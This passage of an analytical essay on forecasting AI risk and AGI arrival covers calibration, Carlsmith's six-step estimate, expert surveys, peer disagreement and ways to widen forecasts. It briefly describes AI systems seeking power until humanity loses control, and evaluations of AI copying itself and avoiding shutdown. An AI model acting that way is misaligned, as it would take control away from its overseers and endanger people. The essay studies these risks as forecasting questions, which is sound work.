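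Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under logarithmic scoring. Only about 1,000 of these would have true probabilities below 1%, and a test limited to such questions would need only those 1,000. Larger errors are even easier to detect. If someone gave a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and 1% was right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds better for AI extinction itself, because nobody has 300 comparable events to score, and a good record on rare geopolitical events might not carry over.

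### Allowing for a flawed argument

The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind a very small estimate can be vastly greater than the estimate itself, a problem we can see without any data on forecasters. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in spoken remarks, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰.

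Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

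The same formula applies to AI. Suppose an argument implies a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. About 85% of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, so improving the original calculation would change the total very little. Even lowering the 0.1% to zero would leave a total of 0.5%.

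| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 0.59% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 81.5% |

The correction raises a tiny estimate many times over, barely changes a moderate one and lowers a very high one. It also implies that forecasters should shrink their estimates toward the probability they would give if their argument turned out to be worthless, rather than toward 50% or a base rate. The more likely the argument is to be worthless, the further they should move.

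A 10% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. An argument can also fail because its background theory is wrong or its model doesn't fit the case, and both are harder to rule out for future AI than for particle physics.

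Ord and colleagues note that extra doubt can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but that when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The harder problem is choosing what risk to assume if the argument is flawed, which the formula doesn't determine. In the AI example, assuming 0.1% leaves the total at 0.1%, while assuming 50% raises it to 5.1%. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two arguments both imply 0.1% and each has a separate 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% and the total falls to about 0.15%. Arguments about AI risk often share assumptions, which would make the improvement smaller.

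### Estimates built by multiplying steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made one of the most detailed estimates of AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can feasibly build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
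| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that have this fault but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps gives about 5%. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the steps, and called his numbers "subjective, unstable". In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Earlier arrival dates alone can hardly explain that increase, because the product would be only 7.9% even if the first step were certain.

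Small changes to the probabilities of the steps can double or halve their product. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%, while lowering them in the same proportions gives about 2.6%. An analyst can't count on such errors to cancel out, because a forecaster who is too optimistic about people's ability to control AI will probably be too optimistic at several steps.

Critics of this method argue that multiplying many moderate probabilities gives a small result. Six steps at 60% each give less than 5%, and ten give 0.6%. People hesitate to say 95% or 99% about anything uncertain, so an analyst can make a risk look small by dividing it into more steps. It is also hard to estimate a later step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI systems are already seeking power in damaging ways, people's precautions have failed at least once, which should raise the chance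 that they will fail again.

The multiplication itself is correct, however. If a catastrophe really requires six things to happen, it is less likely than any one of them. Separate steps also let readers see where they disagree. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so a reader can weigh the evidence for power-seeking apart from the rest. An analyst can check whether the result depends on the number of steps. Carlsmith's first three steps imply a combined probability of 21%, and the last three 25%. If he had been asked for those two numbers directly and said 40% and 50%, the product would have been 20% instead of 5%.

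Another check is to list what has to go right for humanity to survive. If six things had to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be only 26%, which means a 74% risk. If a forecaster's two lists imply risks of 5% and 74%, the way the argument is laid out affects the answer more than the evidence does.

Replacing each step's probability with a range doesn't by itself make the product smaller. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two probabilities are independent, the product is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Its median is 9%, but its mean is 25%, the same as if each step had a 50% probability. If a common cause makes both probabilities low or both high, the mean rises to 41%. Uncertainty about the steps can therefore support Bates's claim that the risk is probably low, even though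 the overall chance of catastrophe is much higher than the median.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of AI risk in policy, though not to making them as an academic exercise. They argue that governments that restrict people's freedom owe them a justification that reasonable people can accept. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of observed small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of human extinction from AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because there is neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory to base them on.

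Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring may also push estimates up, since a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. But forecasters get the best expected score under that rule by reporting the mean of their range, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote. The mean can be far above the most likely value, but it is the right number for a decision, as the earlier examples showed, so the selection effects are a stronger reason to suspect bias.

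Gold (2026) makes a similar complaint about Hubinger's estimate in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Most people who hear "10%" from a senior alignment researcher assume it is an expert measurement, but no field has a record of predicting such events. This is a good reason to explain where a number comes from, as Turner did when he called his estimate intuitive.

Refusing to give a number also has drawbacks. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano's view that there is now a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. One reader could take that to mean 2% and another 40%. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that words like their own "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer. She adds that governments have to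 consider the likelihood of nuclear escalation even though it, like AI catastrophe, lacks a clear set of similar events.

Numbers also expose inconsistencies that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide, as one of Hickman's examples shows by accident. She imagines someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand means the initial estimate should have been at least one in 100,000, ten times what the person gave.

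*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that governments can't avoid using rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger also had no large statistical trials to rely on. But they understood the shuttle's parts much better than anyone understands future AI, so the comparison supports listening to qualitative warnings more than it supports any particular percentage.

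A rough estimate can still be enough for some decisions. If a safety measure is worth adopting whenever the risk exceeds 1%, a government doesn't need to know whether the risk is 5% or 50%, but it does need some reason to think the risk isn't 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and put the burden of proof on those who want them. A commenter on their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

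## Does disagreement among experts show that individuals are overconfident?

Disagreement among experts is useful evidence of overconfidence in their date ranges for AGI, because those ranges can conflict so much that many must be wrong, whatever the true date is. This evidence is available before any forecast comes due. Disagreement is much weaker evidence of overconfidence in risk estimates, because experts' probabilities of catastrophe can differ a hundredfold without proving that many of them are wrong.

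### Ranges that cannot all be right

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% interval of 2027 to 2032 for AGI and another gives 2036 to 2050. These intervals don't overlap, so at least one must miss. One such case is only weak evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster misses one time in ten. But if both forecasters are calibrated and answer the same 100 questions, they should miss about 20 times in total, so their intervals should fail to overlap on at most about 20 questions. If that happens on 40 questions, at least 40 of their 200 intervals are wrong and their average coverage is at most 80%, whatever the true answers are.

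The same check works for a group. The group's coverage can be no higher than the largest share of ranges that contain the same number. If five people give ranges of 10–20, 15–30, 25–40, 35–60 and 50–80, no number lies inside more than two of them, so at most 40% of the ranges can be right.

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) put about 30 questions to his readers. He had met many people with confident opinions about AI who, he thought, would have been just as confident five years earlier, and completely wrong. Half of the questions asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. On one of these, no possible answer fell inside more than half of the readers' ranges, so at least half of the ranges had to be wrong.

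That is five times the share of misses the readers allowed for, but one question can't settle whether they were overconfident, because a single surprise can make many calibrated people miss at once. If 10% of ranges miss on average, half the ranges could miss on as many as one question in five. Carlini's survey had about 15 range questions. If at most half the ranges on one question could be right, but the readers agreed on all the rest, overall coverage could still be as high as 97%. Ruling out 90% coverage would take four such questions.

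The check also can't show what is wrong with the ranges. The forecasters who gave 2027–2032 and 2036–2050 might both need wider ranges, or one of them might have a reasonably wide range in the wrong place. Overlapping ranges don't show that forecasters are well calibrated, either. If every range in a survey included 2050 and AGI arrived in 2028, the ceiling would have been 100%, but the actual coverage could still be close to zero.

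### Do researchers' date ranges pass the test?

We can use the 2023 survey of AI researchers to roughly compare how unsure individuals were with how much they disagreed with each other. The table uses the raw answers that Adamczewski published, from the half of respondents who were given probabilities and answered with years.

| Milestone | Median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance | Middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance |
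|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 and 50 years | 7 to 50 years |
| FAOL | 40 and 100 years | 20 to 200 years |

For HLMI, the two spans are almost the same. For FAOL, the disagreement spans 180 years but the median answers span only 60, which suggests that researchers were far more confident in their own dates than their colleagues' answers justified. But the medians don't show how wide a typical person's range was. The columns also aren't directly comparable, because one covers 80% of a person's probability and the other covers 70% of the people.

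A check like Carlini's avoids both problems. A respondent's 80% interval contains a given date if their 10% date has passed by then and their 90% date hasn't. The share of intervals containing that date is therefore the share of respondents whose 10% date has passed, minus the share whose 90% date has passed. Adamczewski's percentiles give some of these shares directly, and interpolation on a logarithmic scale gives the figures marked "about".

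| Arrival | 10% date has passed | 90% date has passed | Intervals containing the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI after 5 years (2028) | 50% | Under 15% | 35–50% |
| HLMI after 15 years (2038) | About 78% | 15% | About 63% |
| HLMI after 20 years (2043) | 85% | About 23% | About 62% |
| FAOL after 10 years (2033) | 15% | Under 15% | At most 15% |
| FAOL after 35 years (2058) | About 47% | 15% | About 32% |
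| FAOL after 100 years (2123) | 85% | 50% | 35% |

Whatever date HLMI arrives, at most about 63% of the researchers' intervals would contain it, although each interval should have an 80% chance of containing the true date. For FAOL, the maximum is about 35%. These figures are rough because many researchers gave round numbers such as 100 years, so a small change in the date can change whether a whole cluster of intervals contains it.

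The FAOL result is more serious than the HLMI result. At least 65% of researchers' 80% intervals must miss for FAOL, compared with at least 37% for HLMI. If researchers' intervals were calibrated over many questions, a miss rate of 65% or more could occur on at most about three questions in ten, while a rate of 37% or more could occur on up to about half. However, the FAOL result may not reflect overconfidence, because respondents may have pictured different events despite the survey's definition. In that case, their ranges could all be right.

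The table also shows the direction of the error. If HLMI arrived in 2028, roughly half of the intervals would miss, nearly all of them by being too late. If FAOL arrived in 2033, at least 85% would be too late. Respondents whose intervals were too late would need earlier dates as well as wider ranges.

LEAP's experts disagree nearly as much as well-calibrated experts could. Individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. With this split, if the experts' distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, at most 80% of their 80% intervals can contain the true answer, and that happens only when the answer is exactly at the center of the panel's opinions. If the answer is one standard deviation from the center, 60% of the intervals contain it. So the experts' ranges are wide enough only if the center of the panel's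 opinions is almost always very close to the true answer.

Comparing only median forecasts can exaggerate the disagreement between groups. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters gave 90% intervals for when an AI would first pass a set of four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives superforecasters' median date as 2060 and AI experts' as 2046. Their typical intervals were 2035–2120 and 2029–2100, so any date between 2035 and 2100 would fall inside both.

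### How far apart are the risk estimates?

The tournament's participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%, about eight times as much. Individual estimates varied far more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

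The organizers gave prizes for persuasive arguments and had people discuss their forecasts in teams over four months, but few people changed their minds about the risk. Over the same period, the standard deviation of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the rise. The superforecasters' growing agreement doesn't necessarily show that they learned anything, because the scoring for questions about the distant future rewarded people for predicting what others would say.

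In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct approach, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people, some worried about AI and others skeptical. Neither group moved much toward the other. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%.

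Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The two groups understood each other's arguments and didn't expect very different things in the near term. They differed more over what would happen once AI became very capable, and over how much a theoretical argument should shift an estimate based on the historical record, in which no technology has wiped out humanity. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

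Other groups have given estimates in between, or higher ones.

| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% |
| Existential-risk experts, 2022 | Same | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% |
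| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same as the 5% question for researchers | 40–60% |

AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI will cause extinction, and 10% that it will do so because humans lose control of it. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. But different people answered the two questions, and the medians exaggerate the gap. On the broader question, 47% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% on the narrower one. Many people chose 5% or 10%, so this difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. The mean answer to the broader question was 16.2%, more than three times its median, because some researchers gave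 very high numbers.

The 59 leaders who answered the February 2026 survey disagreed too. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 14% to 50%, and the lowest and highest were 5% and 95%. They disagreed less about dates. Half of them put the year with a 50% chance of AGI between 2031 and 2036, and nobody put it after 2045.

Some surveys have measured attitudes instead. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of surveyed national security practitioners rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI as equal to or higher than their own cutoff for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These majorities don't show how far apart the underlying estimates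 are, because someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% might both want to slow down.

### Two calibrated forecasters can disagree every time

The overlap argument doesn't apply to these probabilities. Two ranges that don't overlap can't both contain the actual outcome, but probabilities of 0.12% and 20% both allow for catastrophe and for survival.

Forecasters can disagree on every case and all be perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients with a certain symptom have a disease. One doctor knows only this and tells every patient that the chance is 10%. Another doctor runs a test, which is positive for 160 patients, 80 of whom have the disease, and negative for 840, 20 of whom have it. This doctor tells the first group 50% and the second about 2.4%. Both doctors are perfectly calibrated because the chances they give match how often the disease occurs in each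 group, yet they disagree about every patient. The second doctor's forecasts are sharper because they use more information.

If the skeptics gave 0.12% and the worried group gave 20% on many independent questions, the outcomes would soon show who was miscalibrated. If 20% were the right probability for each event, there would be only about a 1% chance that none of 20 events happened. But AI catastrophe is a single question, and if no catastrophe happened, that would be only weak evidence for the skeptics' estimate over the worried group's.

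Disagreement still shows that somebody could do better. If the two doctors compared notes, the first would adopt the second's numbers. The economist Robert Aumann proved a strong version of this in 1976. If two ideal reasoners start from the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on, then their estimates must be equal. Since AI forecasters publish their numbers and still disagree, they must start from different probabilities or fail to be ideal reasoners. In either case, we can't tell from the disagreement whether the high or the low estimates are wrong.

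### What produces the disagreement

Some experts may know things that others don't. Anthropic's researchers, for example, could presumably see much of the company's acceleration before METR published the estimate that led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts in November. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical than people at leading AI companies that it would lead to explosive growth, and differences in what they know might help explain why.

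But private evidence can't be the main reason for the gap in the tournament or the adversarial collaboration. Participants spent weeks or months explaining their reasons to each other, and the gap remained even though any evidence they could put into words was available to both sides by the end.

Differences in definitions and conditions explain part of the remaining disagreement. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If he thought such measures had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%, lower than Irving's 50%. The safety leaders' 25% includes disempowerment as well as extinction, and it isn't limited to risks from AI. One of them put extinction alone below 10%,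 and another included nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

A group's estimates can also change with the wording of the question. The tournament superforecasters' answers about when Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI imply, by interpolation, roughly a 42% chance by 2070. In a follow-up survey that defined AGI differently, they gave it a 13% chance by the same year. This threefold difference within one group makes an eightfold difference between two groups answering the same question less surprising.

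Selection can create large gaps between groups even if nobody has better evidence. Suppose people's estimates of the risk center on 5%, with the middle 70% ranging from about 1% to 20%. If only the most worried tenth take up careers in AI safety, the typical estimate in that field will be about 38%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, attributes the Harvard audience's high estimates partly to the kind of person who attends such an event, along with a change in the wording and two years of AI progress.

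Selection could also lower the average risk estimate among AI researchers, because people who think AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to build it. But some skeptics stay out of surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions, because he thought they took the existential-risk perspective for granted. The researchers who ran the survey found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could check this only for traits they could observe, which don't include an invited person's opinion of the risk.

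The people at the extremes may not be the only ones at fault, because experts can all be wrong together, in which case the spread of their estimates understates their error. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. The outcome lay outside the range of these groups' forecasts, so the distance between them was a poor measure of the uncertainty. Shared error is also more likely when people adopt the views of a camp, and Field (2025) observes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that online debate about AI risk has begun to turn tribal. If many people take their estimates from the same few essays, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the essays themselves.

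### Should experts move toward their equals?

Philosophers disagree about how a person should respond on learning that a peer, someone equally well informed and equally capable, has reached a different conclusion. In an example by David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason, apart from the disagreement, to think that the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident. Adam Elga defended the "equal weight" view that people should treat all such disagreements the same way.

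Thomas Kelly objected that this ignores the quality of the reasoning. If one friend calculated correctly and the other didn't, the evidence supports the first friend's answer, and that friend did nothing wrong by following it. Giving both answers equal weight gives the mistake undeserved credit. But both friends think they calculated correctly, so neither can use this objection to decide what to do.

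The equal weight view limits how confident forecasters can be when their date ranges don't overlap. If my 90% range doesn't overlap with yours, at most one of them is right. If I also think you are as likely to be right as I am, I can't give my own range more than a 50% chance. If we add another peer whose range overlaps with neither of ours, the limit falls to one third. Anyone who stays at 90% must believe they are a much better forecaster than the others.

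Many AI forecasters believe they are more reliable than those who disagree with them. This isn't always arrogance, because it is hard to tell who is equally reliable. Friends who split a bill can judge each other by a long record of checked answers. Superforecasters can point to their record on geopolitics, and AI experts can point to the tournament's AI questions, on which they did better. Neither record covers extinction, and forecasters' accuracy in the tournament had no clear link to their risk estimates. Elga, who defended the equal weight view, thought it had little force in disputes such as the one over abortion, because the two sides disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as equally reliable on the subject. The skeptics and the worried group similarly disagree about how AI will develop, what goals it will have and how much historical base rates matter.

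That reply can be too convenient, because a forecaster who treats each related disagreement as another reason to discount the other side will never count anyone who disagrees as a peer. Christensen therefore argues that people should judge each other's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute, such as general skill, knowledge and care. By that standard, each group in the adversarial collaboration had at least some reason to take the other's view seriously. I find it hard to see how a skeptic could listen to well-informed people defend 20% and remain nearly certain that they were wrong, or how the worried group could give no weight to forecasters with excellent records.

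However, the two groups could agree to compromise and still disagree about the number. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%. The average would halve the worried group's estimate and raise the skeptics' more than eightyfold. The geometric mean would change both groups' odds by a factor of about 14, in opposite directions. With either method, the skeptics would have to become more worried and the worried group less, so neither group could work out which way to move from a general instruction to be less confident.

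## Should AI forecasts be widened on purpose, and by how much?

Forecasters who think their peers' ranges are usually too narrow can widen their own, even without new evidence about AI. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold "broad timelines", meaning a distribution that takes both early and late arrival seriously, but he doesn't give a rule for how broad it should be. Three methods could provide one, and the choice between them can determine whether the chance of early arrival goes up or down.

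### Ord's argument

Ord's first premise is that well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world. They come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence well. Anyone with a narrow range must think that people who disagree are very unlikely to have the better judgment on this question, but between equals, the other person has the better judgment half the time. His second premise is that many leading forecasters already hold broad distributions, including people known for predicting early dates. He suggests that it would be reasonable to average three distributions from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects later dates.

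The second premise gives readers a reason to stop quoting single years, but it gives forecasters little reason to widen their ranges, which are already broad. Ord calls his distribution broader than Kokotajlo's from early 2026, and it is broader in years, since his 80% interval is about 97 years long and Kokotajlo's is about 24. In proportion, the two are close. The late end of Ord's interval is 33 times as far away as the early end, compared with 25 times for Kokotajlo's. The main difference is that Ord's median was 12 years away and Kokotajlo's was four, so a reader who switched from Kokotajlo's forecast to Ord's would mostly be adopting a later forecast, not a wider one.

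The news of November 2026 weakened the second premise. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now put the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 at 35–65%. Such a distribution can still have a long tail, but it is far from "no idea when it will happen", which is how Ord summarized Kokotajlo's earlier one. The first premise has held up better. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect late dates usually doubt the next step, from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do everything else. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics, along with people such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

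### What a broad forecast means for plans

Ord warns governments against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient. A mayor whose experts give the local volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because that is more likely. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which will probably happen only when it is too late to do much. In a later interview, he said the mayor needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it takes ten.

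Ord thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake and neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, he expects different leaders, different companies in front and perhaps a stronger Chinese chip industry. Plans that depend on today's politics would then lose much of their value.

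One critic who replied to the essay agreed that distributions should be broad but still thought most people should focus on early arrival, because fewer people are working on that case, its risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present. The critic also argued that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year project is of little use if AI comes in two years.

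The force of this objection depends on the forecast, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a quick project is worth 10 units if AI arrives within five years and 6 if it arrives later, while a slow project is worth 0 if AI arrives within five years and 15 if it arrives later. The slow project is better as long as the chance of arrival within five years is below 47%, or below 33% if the quick project keeps its full value when AI comes late. With either threshold, the slow project is better at Ord's 20%, and the quick one is better at the critic's 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. Ord and the critic can therefore agree that the distribution should be broad and still disagree about which project to choose.

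Others who replied doubted that work aimed at early arrival is harmless if AI comes late. A company that believes AI is imminent may join the race in order to influence it, and so speed it up. Another objection was that Ord's milestone combines events that could be years apart, such as AI being able to take over and AI doubling the pace of technological progress. Ord answered that he wants to know the deadline for useful work, and that a precise test, such as AI replacing 99% of remote jobs, would require a second forecast of how the test relates to that deadline. This is a fair reason to use a vague milestone, but some of the forecast's breadth then comes from the milestone's definition.

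In the interview, Ord accepted that work on early arrival has special advantages and said governments give that possibility far too little weight. He recommended that people specialize, with some preparing for early arrival and others for late, so that together they cover the range. He also argued that losing 20% or even 50% of a slow project's value matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good. Both that argument and the critic's depend on the probability of early arrival, which deliberate widening changes.

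### Multiplying the spread

The most direct method uses a forecaster's past results. Suppose someone's 80% intervals have contained the truth only half the time, and their errors follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around their central estimates. In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the center and 50% lie within 0.67. The forecaster set the ends of each interval 1.28 of their own standard deviations from the center, but the results show that the ends were only 0.67 true standard deviations away. The true spread is therefore 1.28/0.67, or about 1.9 times the stated one. In general, the stretch factor is

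k = z(stated confidence) / z(observed coverage)

where z(c) is the number of standard deviations on either side of the center that contain a share c of a normal distribution.

For AGI dates, it makes sense to apply the widening factor, here 1.9, to the logarithm of the waiting time. Take a forecast with a median of 5 years and an 80% interval of 2 to 12.5 years. Widening it in ordinary years would put the early end 0.7 years in the past. On a logarithmic scale, both ends are the same distance from the median, a factor of 2.5. Raising 2.5 to the power 1.9 gives 5.7, so the new interval is 5/5.7 to 5 × 5.7 years, or about 0.9 to 28.5. The median stays at 5 years, but the chance of arrival within 2 years rises from 10% to 25%, as does the chance of a wait longer than 12.5 years. The average wait rises from about 6.5 years to 12.6, because the late tail stretches by more years than the early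 one.

This correction assumes that the misses fall on both sides of the interval. Coverage would also be about 50% if the forecaster's intervals were wide enough but their dates were consistently about 1.3 standard deviations too late. Dividing all the waiting times by about 2.5 would then be the right correction, giving a median of 2 years and an interval of 0.8 to 5. The early end is nearly the same under both corrections, but the late end is 28.5 years if the interval is widened and 5 years if the dates are moved earlier.

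A single widening factor may not fit the whole distribution. For the students Alpert and Raiffa tested, the formula gives a factor of about 1.6 for ranges meant to hold half of the true values. For ranges meant to hold 98%, it gives about 2.7 in the two groups with the worst reported results. The students' errors had longer tails than a normal distribution, so a factor taken from 80% intervals could still leave the probability of extreme dates too low.

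### Blending in an outside forecast

Another method is to mix the forecast with a distribution that ignores the details of current AI. One candidate uses only how long people have been trying. Suppose a goal has gone unmet for A years, and the present is equally likely to be any point between the start of the effort and its success. The chance of success within the next t years is then

P(T ≤ t) = t / (A + t)

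AI research got its name in 1956, so A is 70. The formula gives a 50% chance of success within another 70 years and an 80% interval from about 8 to 630 years.

The table applies both methods to the forecast with a median of 5 years. The blend gives 80% weight to that forecast and 20% to the outside distribution.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
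| Original | 2 years | 5 years | 12.5 years | 10% |
| Stretched by 1.9 | 0.9 years | 5 years | 28.5 years | 25% |
| Outside distribution alone | 8 years | 70 years | 630 years | 3% |
| Blend | 2.1 years | 6 years | 70 years | 9% |

Blending extends the late end of the forecast much further than stretching does, but slightly lowers the chance of arrival within two years. Compared with the original forecast, stretching would give a government two and a half times as much reason to prepare for the next two years, and blending would give it slightly less.

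Whether blending raises or lowers the forecast also depends on the start date. If one counts from 2012, when a neural network's win in an image-recognition contest set off the current boom, the goal has gone unmet for 14 years. The outside distribution then gives a 12.5% chance of success within 2 years, so the blend slightly raises the original 10%. Measuring effort instead of years changes the result even more. If the total effort ever spent on AI doubles every five years, the next five years will add as much effort as all the years before, and the same reasoning gives a 50% chance of success in that time. The median can therefore be 70 years or 5, depending on what one counts and from when, so the rule gives little guidance by itself.

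In a footnote to its December 2025 forecast, the AI Futures Project applies a similar rule to trends, guessing that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. A trend in AI capabilities that has held for seven years would have a good chance of continuing for several more, which supports early dates, but applying the rule to how long the goal has gone unmet supports late ones. The group uses the rule as a reason not to extrapolate confidently thirty years ahead, a weaker conclusion that is easier to defend.

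The same forecast shows how people widen forecasts by judgment. Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and ignored possible data shortages. Lengthening the time to every date by the same factor as the median would have produced more than half of that 23-year extension, so he mostly made the forecast later rather than less certain. Kokotajlo kept his median and added probability at both ends, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. The surprise in November was on the early side, where only Kokotajlo had added probability.

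### Lowering the confidence attached to a range

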